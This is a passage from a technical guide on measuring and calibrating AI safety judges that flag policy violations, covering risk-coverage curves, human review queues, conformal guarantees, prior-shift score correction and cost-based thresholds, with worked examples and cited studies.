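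A more serious limit is the lack of borderline cases, which unanimous voting is most likely to miss. Suppose a judge flags a blatant violation on 99% of runs and a subtler one on 80%. If the runs are independent, requiring all five to flag a violation catches the blatant one 95% of the time but the subtler one only 33%. A test set of only blatant violations would therefore show almost no loss of recall.

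Rohlfs and colleagues keep a record of outputs on which the runs disagreed, and labelling a sample of these would reveal some of the missed violations. But the process ends at the first run that finds no failure, so an output that passes on the first run never enters the record, even if the next four runs would all have flagged it. Estimating the recall of such a system therefore also requires labelling a random sample of the outputs that passed on the first run.

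## Risk–coverage curves and human review

Few operators let a judge decide every case. Many accept its confident verdicts and send the least confident ones to human reviewers, a practice known as abstention or selective classification. Coverage is the share of outputs that the judge decides without review, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

selective risk = wrong automatic verdicts / all automatic verdicts

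A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the operator sends more verdicts to review. At a threshold of 0.5, judge A's confidence is lowest for the 500 replies scored 0.60, then for those scored 0.10 (confidence 0.90), 0.95 and 0.001 (confidence 0.999).

| Scores sent to review | Coverage | Violations passed | Compliant replies flagged | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
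| None | 100% | 150 | 650 | 0.80% |
| 0.60 | 99.5% | 150 | 250 | 0.40% |
| 0.60 and 0.10 | 98.5% | 98 | 250 | 0.35% |
| 0.60, 0.10 and 0.95 | 98% | 98 | 0 | 0.10% |

A system can have low selective risk and still miss many violations. Reviewing 2% of the replies cuts selective risk from 0.80% to 0.10%, but the 98 remaining errors are all missed violations, almost a fifth of the 500 in the data. A judge that passes every reply would catch no violations, yet its selective risk at full coverage would be only 0.5%.

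### Separate curves for misses and false flags

Plotting false alarms and missed violations separately shows which errors human review removes. Sending the replies scored 0.60 to reviewers halves selective risk but catches no additional violations, because the judge had already flagged all of these replies. The next 1,000 reviews find 52 violations that the judge had passed but lower selective risk only from 0.40% to 0.35%, so an operator who stopped where the curve flattens would miss these violations.

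Both curves need fixed denominators, namely all 500 violations and all 99,500 compliant replies. If the team instead divides missed violations by the violations the judge decides automatically, the result is 30% at full coverage, 28% at 98.5% and 100% at 98%. The rate jumps to 100% because reviewers take over the 250 violations the judge had caught, leaving only those it missed.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) plots a separate curve for a rare class in two image datasets. Its models were trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. With stronger privacy, the models became worse at ranking their verdicts on the rare images by correctness, and even accepted wrong verdicts before correct ones. Reviewing such a model's least confident verdicts does little to catch its errors on the rare class.

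Measuring discrimination on the accepted cases can be misleading too. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, tested abstention by confidence on a data set with 6.7% positive cases. The area under the ROC curve for the accepted cases fell from 0.86 at a target coverage of 99% to 0.74 at 75%. Their method, which abstains on a band of scores chosen to improve the ranking, raised the area from 0.87 to 0.90, but generally gave lower accuracy on the accepted cases. In the extreme case of Judge A, the area falls from 0.90 to 0.5 at 98% coverage because every remaining reply has the same score. People now decide the cases that the judge had ranked highest, so this drop doesn't mean that review made the system worse.

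### Weighting errors by cost

Counting every error equally is rarely right for a safety rule. If a missed violation is m times as bad as a false flag, a cost-weighted version of selective risk is

(m × violations passed + compliant replies flagged) / automatic verdicts

With m = 19, as in the earlier blocking example, judge A's weighted result falls from 0.035 at full coverage to 0.019 at 98%. The judge that passes everything gets 0.095, so the weighted measure ranks the two correctly.

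Expected losses also determine which verdicts people should review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider three goals an operator might have: minimising total loss when each review adds to it, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. They prove that reviewing the verdicts with the highest expected loss is optimal for all three. If several verdicts tie at the cut-off, the operator may have to choose among them at random.

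For a group of replies with violation rate v, passing a reply has an expected loss of m × v and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − v.

| Score | Verdict | Violation rate | Expected cost, m = 1 | Expected cost, m = 19 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | Violation | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | Violation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | Compliant | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | Compliant | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

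If both errors are equally bad, people should review the replies scored 0.60 first, then those scored 0.95. If a miss is 19 times as bad, they should start with the replies scored 0.10. Ranking the replies by Judge A's confidence gives neither order. It puts the 0.95 group after the 0.10 group because the judge is overconfident in its top flags. Calibration therefore affects the review queue, even though selective risk depends only on the order of the verdicts.

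The table also shows that only one in 1,000 of the lowest-scoring replies is a violation, so reviewing them all is worthwhile only if catching one violation is worth more than the effort of 1,000 reviews.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a cost-based review system for content moderation. They trained a small model to predict whether a language model's verdict was right, using its token probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers, "inconclusive evidence" and "inconclusive definition". Cases with unclear evidence go to senior reviewers, while an unclear definition prompts a change to the policy. On a test set of about 900 text judgments, 150 of them wrong, they report a cost of $38 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence measure and $127 for trusting every verdict.

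Their cost formula exaggerates the saving. It charges for every error that gets through and also subtracts the same amount for every error that reviewers catch, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. With that benefit counted once, the published figures imply that the new method costs about $123, which is still much less than the $219 for simple confidence but hardly less than trusting every verdict. This is partly because a review cost 64% as much as an error in their tests, so reviewing a verdict saved money only if the verdict was more likely wrong than right. They also used the same cost for misses and false flags. Review would be far more valuable for a rule where preventing one missed violation justifies dozens of reviews.

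### Abstention and costs in Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* measured selective risk for its six general-purpose models on the balanced set of items described earlier.

| Model | Risk at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
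| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

At 50% coverage, with the least confident half of the items sent to human review, risk on the remaining items fell by between 7 percentage points (OLMo) and 13.5 (Mistral). Reviewing a random half would leave the risk unchanged on average, so every model's confidence helped. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models but gained the least from review. Similarly, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at picking out errors, despite their worse calibration. A team choosing a signal for its review queue should test how well each signal ranks errors instead of relying on ECE.

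These risks on a balanced set don't carry over to traffic with rare violations. To compare models at other prevalences, *Safety-Flag* uses the cost

(1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false flag. When both errors cost the same and at most 5% of content is harmful, the analysis prefers OLMo, which misses 54% of harmful items. At a prevalence of 5%, OLMo's cost is 0.120, compared with 0.181 for Qwen2.5-32B, which misses only 9% but flags almost twice as many benign items.

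The comparison leaves out the option of passing everything, which has a lower expected loss of πλ, or 0.05 in this case. At the measured error rates, OLMo never has the lowest expected loss, because whenever misses are weighted heavily enough for it to beat passing everything, Qwen2.5-32B does better still. At a prevalence of 0.5%, passing everything has a lower expected loss than using any of the six models unless a miss is at least 40 times as bad as a false flag. The models might raise fewer false flags on ordinary traffic than on these benchmarks, which would lower that threshold. Even so, an analysis with λ = 1 mostly shows that the weights are wrong for a safety rule.

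### Which replies to review first

Reviewing the least confident verdicts first makes sense if the rest are enforced automatically. But some operators let only human reviewers block a reply, so any violation they don't review reaches the user. These operators need a workload curve, which plots the share of violations caught against the share of outputs reviewed.

Reviewers catch more violations by starting with the highest scores than with the least confident verdicts. If they start with the highest scores, the share of violations they catch equals judge A's recall at each threshold, which is 50% after they review 0.5% of the replies and 80.4% after 2%. Beyond that, another 1,000 reviews find only about one more violation. If they start with the least confident verdicts, the first 0.5% of replies contain 20% of the violations and the first 1.5% contain 30%.

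The choice is harder if the judge blocks every flagged reply unless a reviewer overrules it. The table shows the average number of errors left in that case.

| Replies reviewed | Low confidence first: violations missed | Low confidence first: false flags | High score first: violations missed | High score first: false flags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 150 | 650 | 150 | 650 |
| 500 | 150 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
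| 1,000 | 124 | 250 | 150 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 98 | 250 | 124 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

Up to about 700 reviews, reviewing the least confident verdicts first leaves fewer total errors than reviewing the highest-scored replies first. Beyond that, starting with the highest scores leaves fewer, because judge A makes many more false flags than misses. For catching missed violations, a better order than either is to review the 1,000 replies scored 0.10 first, which would reduce the misses to 98.

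#### A measure of moderators and model together

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the same two orders for toxic comments. They trained several versions of the language model BERT on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. They assumed that moderators could review a share α of the comments and never made mistakes. The accuracy of the combined system is then

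collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed verdicts that were wrong. When people review judge A's 500 least confident verdicts, 80% of those verdicts are wrong, so collaborative accuracy is 99.2% + 0.5% × 80%, or 99.6%. This is barely above the 99.5% of a judge that passes everything without review. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that the measure flatters models biased towards the common class. They prefer collaborative AUC, which is the area under the ROC or precision–recall curve after moderators have corrected the verdicts they reviewed.

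Starting with uncertain comments scored higher on the ROC version than starting with the most toxic ones at every review level they tested. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the order mattered more than changing the model. On the news comments, however, review efficiency was higher when moderators started with the most toxic comments, for models trained in the usual way and once moderators could review about 2% of comments. This is probably because the models, like judge A, made more false flags than misses. Kivlichan and colleagues note that starting with the most toxic comments reduces false flags but may leave more misses. For platforms where only moderators can remove content, they suggest a queue that mixes very toxic and very uncertain comments.

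The experiment also confirms that good calibration isn't necessary for a useful queue. Training with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, raised the ECE of the standard BERT model on news comments from 0.013 to 0.197. Yet models trained this way had clearly better collaborative AUC. The results may be too optimistic, because real moderators make mistakes and may find uncertain comments especially hard to judge.

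### The area under the curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Researchers often use it to compare methods without choosing a review level. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that this is the same as averaging the errors with a weight of

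−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of verdicts with equal or lower confidence. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.7, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a weight of 6.9.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this gives too much influence to a few very confident errors. AURC can even prefer a method that has lower accuracy and is worse at ranking its errors. They trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk, which shrinks as coverage falls, so a single error has a huge effect when the judge decides few cases. Their replacement divides by all outputs:

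generalized risk = wrong automatic verdicts / all outputs

This equals one minus collaborative accuracy when reviewers make no mistakes. The area under its curve, called AUGRC, gives each error a weight of G, so even the most confident error counts only twice as much as one at the median. It also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

Here acc is accuracy, and A is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Raising either always improves AUGRC. Judge A has acc = 0.992 and A = 0.93.

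If judge A in the example data scored its top 500 replies 0.9999 instead of 0.95, its verdicts would be the same, but the 250 false flags among those replies would become its most confident errors.

| Judge | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge A | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| Judge A with top scores of 0.9999 | 0.0167 | 0.0030 |
| Passes everything with equal confidence | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |

Both measures rightly get worse, because reviewers who start with the judge's least confident verdicts would now reach those false flags last. But AURC rises about sixteenfold and AUGRC about fivefold, so a rare group of flags can dominate AURC if the judge is extremely confident about them.

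Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image data sets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six. Resampling the test data indicated that the rankings were stable under each measure, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that the choice of measure matters in practice, but not which measure is better. An example from CIFAR-10, a set of small images, is more telling. One method had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its answers by confidence. The other method made 446 errors, but its AURC was largely determined by a handful of very confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC could similarly exaggerate the effect of reviewers' labelling mistakes when a judge is tested on a safety rule.

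Both areas include a wider range of coverage levels than an operator needs. Over 90% of judge A's AURC comes from coverage below 98%, where people would have to review more than 2,000 of the 100,000 replies. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk at a fixed coverage suitable for a specific application, and they suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverage levels are irrelevant. Neither area separates misses from false flags, so a safety team would still have to do that.

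### Guarantees for judges that abstain

Some recent methods choose the confidence threshold so that selective risk stays below a limit α. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for language models that judge whether answers to factual questions are correct.

1. Collect a random sample of labelled cases with the judge's verdicts and confidence.
2. For each possible threshold, count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, and calculate the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate.
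3. Choose a threshold that accepts as many verdicts as possible while keeping the upper limit at or below α.

If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α with 95% confidence, provided new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Searching many thresholds on the same labels weakens this guarantee, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

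When a verdict is uncertain, the full system searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if the judge is still uncertain. With α = 20%, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of factual questions from 7% to 82%. Error rates averaged over 100 random splits of the data stayed at or below the limit in every setting, but these averages don't show how often an individual split exceeded it.

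*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a similar guarantee and points out the complication that the underlying loss doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. For example, if the altered judge A kept only its 500 most confident verdicts, its selective risk would be 50%.

#### What the guarantee says about violations

Unless a limit on overall selective risk is lower than the prevalence of violations, a judge can meet it while missing every violation. Suppose the team wants α = 1% and labels 2,000 random replies. A judge that passes every reply would typically make ten errors, for an upper limit of 0.85%, so it would qualify with no human review. Judge A would typically make 16 errors at full coverage, for an upper limit of 1.2%, so it would have to send its least confident verdicts to reviewers. The guarantee would be valid for both judges.

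More generally, if selective risk is at most α, the share of all violations that the judge passes automatically is at most

α × coverage / π

With α = 1% and π = 0.5%, this limit is about 200%, so it has no effect. To ensure that the judge passes at most 10% of violations, α would have to be about 0.05%. Showing that the judge meets this target would take about 6,000 labels, even if it made no errors in the sample.

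*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the approach with a joint guarantee on the risk among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted and the usefulness of the system. This could help a safety team if its measure of usefulness penalized missed violations heavily, but a judge could miss every violation and still satisfy a joint guarantee based on plain accuracy.

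The team can instead apply the exact upper limit to labelled violations alone, much like the separate conformal cut-offs described earlier. The limit then applies to the share of violations the judge passes without review, so compliant replies can't dilute it. Finding enough violations is again difficult. A random sample of 2,000 replies would contain about ten, and even if the judge passed none of them, the 95% upper limit on the share it passes would be 26%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 violations with none passed, which would mean labelling about 5,800 randomly chosen replies.

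## Correcting scores for the real violation rate

Judge A's scores are too high in the example traffic but would be too low on a balanced test set. If a team counts each of the 500 violations 199 times, so that violations and compliant replies have equal weight, the violation rate rises at every score.

| Score from judge A | Violation rate in traffic | Violation rate with equal classes |
|---|---:|---:|
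| 0.001 | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| 0.10 | 5.2% | 91.6% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 98.0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 99.5% |

When violations and non-violations are equally common, judge A's ECE is 0.19, about 40 times its value in traffic, and every score is too low. The judge is the same in both cases, so calibration depends on the population as well as the judge. A team that saw only the balanced results would raise the scores, which would make them worse calibrated in traffic.

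### Adjusting by the prior odds

If a score is calibrated at one prevalence, Bayes' rule gives the right score at another. The odds that an output is a violation are

P(violation | score) / P(compliant | score) = π / (1 − π) × P(score | violation) / P(score | compliant)

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. The second compares how often violations and compliant outputs get this score. If that comparison is the same in both populations, only the prior odds change. A score p that is calibrated at prevalence π therefore becomes p′ at prevalence π′, where

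p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Elkan proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a version for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Lowering the prevalence from 50% to 0.5% divides those odds by 199, to 0.095, which is a probability of 8.7%.

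| Score calibrated at 50% prevalence | At 5% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 33% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 83% | 50% |

Small differences between scores near 1 become very large after the adjustment. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the formula turns a score of 99 into 33% but leaves 100 at 100%, so a judge that states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 can't produce an adjusted score between 33% and 100%.

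Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found the same sensitivity in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In a simulation, they compared two forests that differed only in how many variables each tree considered at a time. The forests' highest predictions were 0.984 and 0.952 before the adjustment, and 0.649 and 0.373 after it. On wildfire data from Alberta, changing this setting and the share of fire-free cases kept for training moved the adjusted forecast of the number of fires by more than 40%.

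### Conditions for the adjustment

The formula works only if the original scores are calibrated in the first population. Suppose a team wrongly assumes that judge A is calibrated at 50% prevalence and adjusts its raw scores for a prevalence of 0.5%. The score of 0.95 becomes 8.7%, although half of the replies with that score in traffic are violations. The adjusted scores add up to 48 violations, but there are 500. If the team first replaces the raw scores with the violation rates observed on the balanced data (0.166, 0.916, 0.980 and 0.995), the formula returns the exact violation rates in traffic.

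The other condition is that scores have the same distribution within each class in both populations. *Shift Happens* (2021) uses the term "prior probability shift" for a change that meets this condition. Benchmarks often break the condition by including harmless items that resemble harmful ones. In *Safety-Flag*, for example, Gemma-2-9B flagged 34% of the benign prompts from XSTest, which are written to look unsafe, but only 7% of the benign items from ToxiChat.

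Suppose the compliant replies in a dosage benchmark are so difficult that judge A gives 2.5% of them a score of 0.95, compared with 0.25% of compliant replies in traffic. With equal classes, 95% of the benchmark replies with that score would be violations. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the formula would convert this to 9%, when the true rate in traffic is 50%. Blatant synthetic violations make the formula overestimate the rate, because they get high scores more often than natural violations do.

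Real changes in traffic can break the condition too. If users start asking twice as many questions about medicines, the chatbot may produce twice as many violations and also twice as many compliant replies that look like violations. Half of the replies scored 0.95 would still be violations, so a corrected score of 0.50 would still be right, but the formula would raise it to 0.67 because prevalence had doubled. *Shift Happens* uses the term covariate shift for this kind of change, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of a violation for a given input doesn't. A team can distinguish covariate shift from the kind of change the formula assumes by labelling a fresh sample of high-scoring replies.

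### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Saerens and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) sets out:

1. Start with the old prevalence.
2. Adjust every score in the new data to the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Take the average adjusted score as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

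Suppose judge A's scores are corrected for a prevalence of 0.5%, and prevalence then doubles while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. The method's successive estimates of prevalence rise from 0.5% to 0.65%, then to 0.76%, and eventually settle at 1.0%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the quantity this method maximises has no false peaks where the estimates could get stuck.

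The method's accuracy depends on the quality of the scores. With judge A's raw scores and unchanged traffic, its estimate would start at the correct 0.5% and settle at 1.4%. Alexandari and colleagues suggest using the average score on the original data as the starting prevalence, so that the estimate doesn't move when the data hasn't changed. For judge A, the estimate would then stay at 0.97%, still almost twice the true rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the original paper also assumed a reasonably accurate classifier, and that later work rarely mentions this.

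### Temperature, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A team with labels from the traffic itself can fit a correction directly, without assumptions about a benchmark. The main methods differ in how flexibly they can adjust the scores.

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a number T. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it.
- An offset adds the same amount to the log-odds of every score, as the prior-odds formula does, but the team estimates the amount from labels.
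- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it combines the first two methods.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can follow any pattern that preserves the order of the scores.

The table shows the first three methods fitted to the full example data. The team chooses the temperature and the Platt parameters to minimise log loss, as is usual, and chooses the offset so that the expected total is correct. Isotonic regression would reproduce the observed rates exactly.

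| Score from judge A | Observed rate | Temperature | Offset | Platt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Expected violations | 500 | 1,064 | 500 | 500 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |

Temperature scaling makes judge A worse. It divides each score's log-odds by T, which can't change their sign, so no score can cross 0.5 and 0.60 can't become 0.20. Lowering the top scores also raises the 98,000 lowest ones, so the best temperature is only 1.1, and the expected total moves further from the true total.

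The offset corrects the total but leaves the top score far too high, because judge A's scores are more inflated at the top than lower down. Platt scaling fixes most of both problems. Similarly, Alexandari and colleagues found on image data that temperature scaling left the average predictions out of line with the true class shares, and that adding an offset for each class largely removed this bias. With two classes, temperature scaling with these offsets is the same as Platt scaling.

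#### How much data each method needs

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) compared these methods in simulations with known true probabilities. Undersampling means training a model on all the rare cases but only some of the common ones. The simulations covered four models trained this way: one that was perfect apart from the effect of the sampling, one that gave scores too close to 0.5, one that gave scores too close to 0 or 1, and one that was nearly right on average but made random errors. The table shows the typical error for the first three, in percentage points, when 0.22% of cases were positive and the methods had 100,000 cases to learn from, or about 220 positives. For the fourth, the prior-odds formula and Platt scaling on log-odds did about equally well.

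| Correction | Perfect apart from sampling | Too close to 0.5 | Too extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prior-odds formula | 0 | 0.145 | 0.881 |
| Platt scaling on raw scores | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.045 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The last column is probably the most relevant to safety judges, since so many of them are overconfident. In that column, the prior-odds formula alone had ten times the error of the next worst method. Isotonic regression did about as well there as Platt scaling on log-odds only when it had a million cases, about 2,200 of them positive.

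The table also shows that the results of Platt scaling depend on whether its input is the raw score or the score's log-odds. Many implementations use the raw score. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version cannot correct a model whose only error comes from undersampling, because undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant. In their simulation, it severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive. They generally recommend fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds, but with only 220 positives, the curve was no better than a straight line for the extreme model and clearly worse for the perfect one.

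### Temperatures fitted on benchmarks

*Safety-Flag* used half of its items to fit one temperature to each of its six general-purpose models, and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
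| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

These are large improvements on held-out items, but half of those items are harmful. Pulling uncertain scores towards 0.5 makes sense when classes are equal, because 0.5 is the right score for an output without evidence either way. At a prevalence of 0.5%, that score should be 0.005. Gemma's temperature of 6.2 turns a score of 0.001 into 0.25, so applying it to 98,000 ordinary replies with that score would predict about 24,000 violations. A team using a temperature from a balanced benchmark has to apply the prior-odds formula afterwards, subject to all the conditions above.

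Llama's remaining error of 0.118 is probably due to the missing offset. Llama flags 85% of benign items, and temperature scaling alone can't move those scores below 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested a harder case by fitting the temperature on XSTest and applying it to the other data sets. For responses, HarmBench-Mistral's average ECE fell from 17.8% to 14.6%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. WildGuard's average on prompts fell only slightly, from 14.4% to 14.0%.

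Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which needs no labels. It divides each class's probability by its average over a batch of outputs, then rescales the results. This removes a judge's preference for one answer, but it also removes real differences in how common the classes are. On two benchmarks that contain only unsafe prompts, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% and from 6.3% to 30.6%. They suspect that differences in class shares explain its poor results. Rare violations would cause the same problem in the other direction, and on the example traffic, batch calibration would turn judge A's score of 0.10 into 0.92.

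### Training on balanced data

Developers often balance the classes before training so that a model doesn't ignore the rare one. They may delete common cases, duplicate rare ones, or create artificial rare cases by blending real ones, a method called SMOTE. Elkan considered a balanced training set reasonable when the eventual prevalence is unknown, because the formula can adjust the probabilities later. Recent experiments suggest that balancing usually helps little and often distorts the probabilities in ways the formula can't fully correct.

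Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total, using each of the three methods for making the classes equal in size. None consistently improved the ROC area, and the median change was between −0.002 and −0.01. Median Brier scores got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

The prior-odds formula predicts much of this damage. In a data set where 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, equalising the classes multiplies the prior odds by 8, which adds 2.08 to the log-odds. The calibration intercept, which measures how far the predicted log-odds are too low (or, if negative, too high), was between −2.05 and −2.12 for the three balanced versions of a logistic regression and 0.05 for the version trained on the original data. Applying an offset to the log-odds would correct nearly all of this error.

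Other models got worse in ways that an offset can't correct. On a data set where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE reduced the ROC area of one automated system from 0.84 to 0.73. Its calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme, fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, reached similar conclusions from 18 simulated scenarios with 2,000 data sets each. When 2% of cases were positive, only models trained without balancing had intercepts centred on 0, although their calibration also varied a lot between data sets. Adding an offset to every model brought the intercepts to 0 but left the slopes unchanged, and balanced models were still rarely better than unbalanced ones. The main exceptions were some support vector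 machines and random forests.

These studies used small statistical models on medical data, so they are indirect evidence about guard models built from language models. But the shift in prior odds applies to any model that learns the class shares of its training data. If 0.5% of the cases a guard model judges are violations, a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples would overstate the odds of a violation by a factor of 199, even if its training were otherwise perfect.

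### Fitting and re-measuring with few violations

A correction always looks good on the labels used to fit it. Carriero and colleagues fitted each offset on the same validation data they used to measure the intercept, which guaranteed an intercept of 0. The team therefore has to test its own correction on separate labels.

1. Draw a labelled sample from real traffic, with extra labels for high scores and a record of the sampling weights.
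2. Split the labels at random within each score group, half for fitting and half for testing.
3. Choose the method before looking at the test half. An offset suits a handful of violations, Platt scaling a few dozen or more, and isotonic regression many hundreds.
4. Fit the correction with the sampling weights.
5. On the test half, compare the expected and observed totals, then the average corrected score and the violation rate among the highest-scoring replies.

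The numbers of violations in step 3 are rough guides. With the Neyman allocation described earlier, 2,000 labels would contain about 95 violations, or about 48 in each half, which is enough for Platt scaling. The test half would include about 66 labeled replies with a score of 0.95. If half of those replies were violations, the 95% interval for the violation rate would run from about 38% to 62%. That would show that 0.95 was too high and would be consistent with a corrected score of 0.54, but the interval would be too wide to distinguish 0.54 from 0.50.

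The low-score group is again the weak point. The fitting half would have about 820 labels there, each standing for about 120 replies, and about 44% of the time none of them would be a violation. Isotonic regression would then give all 98,000 replies in the group a score of exactly 0, and the first violation among them would make log loss infinite. Platt scaling avoids exact zeros, but a single labeled violation in this group can still change the whole fit. Refitting without that label is a useful check on how much the scores depend on it.

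If there are too few violations to split in half, the team can use cross-validation, dividing the labels into five parts, fitting the correction on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been tested once. With only ten violations in a random sample, even a single offset would be uncertain by a factor of two or more in the odds, so the team should report the correction as provisional.

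Phelps and colleagues point out that anyone who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best test result needs another data set to get an unbiased estimate of that method's performance. With few violations, it is usually better to choose one simple method in advance.

### Choosing a threshold after correction

High probabilities are hard to reach when violations are rare. For a corrected score to exceed 0.5 at a prevalence of 0.5%, violations must get the original score more than 199 times as often as compliant replies do. Judge A's top score barely meets this requirement, since 50% of violations and 0.25% of compliant replies get it, a ratio of 200. After correction and rounding to two decimals, that score is 0.50. An operator who still flags only scores above 0.5 would then flag nothing and might wrongly conclude that the correction had broken the judge.

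The threshold should come from the costs of the possible outcomes. Elkan gives the general rule, which is to flag an output when its probability of being a violation is at least

(C₁ − C₂) / (C₁ − C₂ + C₃ − C₄)

where C₁ is the cost of flagging a compliant output, C₂ of passing a compliant output, C₃ of passing a violation and C₄ of flagging a violation. If correct decisions cost nothing and a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrong block, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.05. If each flag goes to a reviewer instead, the operator pays for the review whether or not the reply is a violation, so C₁ and C₄ are equal. When a missed violation costs as much as 100 reviews and reviewers make no mistakes, the threshold is 0.01.

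Prevalence doesn't appear in the rule, because the corrected scores already account for it. If prevalence fell to 0.1% and the scores within each class stayed the same, judge A's top three corrected scores would fall from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.052 to 0.17, 0.047 and 0.011. With the threshold still at 0.05, the operator would flag only the top group instead of all three. An operator who can't change the scores can move the threshold instead. For a judge calibrated on balanced data, flagging at 0.913 has the same effect as adjusting its scores to a prevalence of 0.5% and flagging at 0.05.
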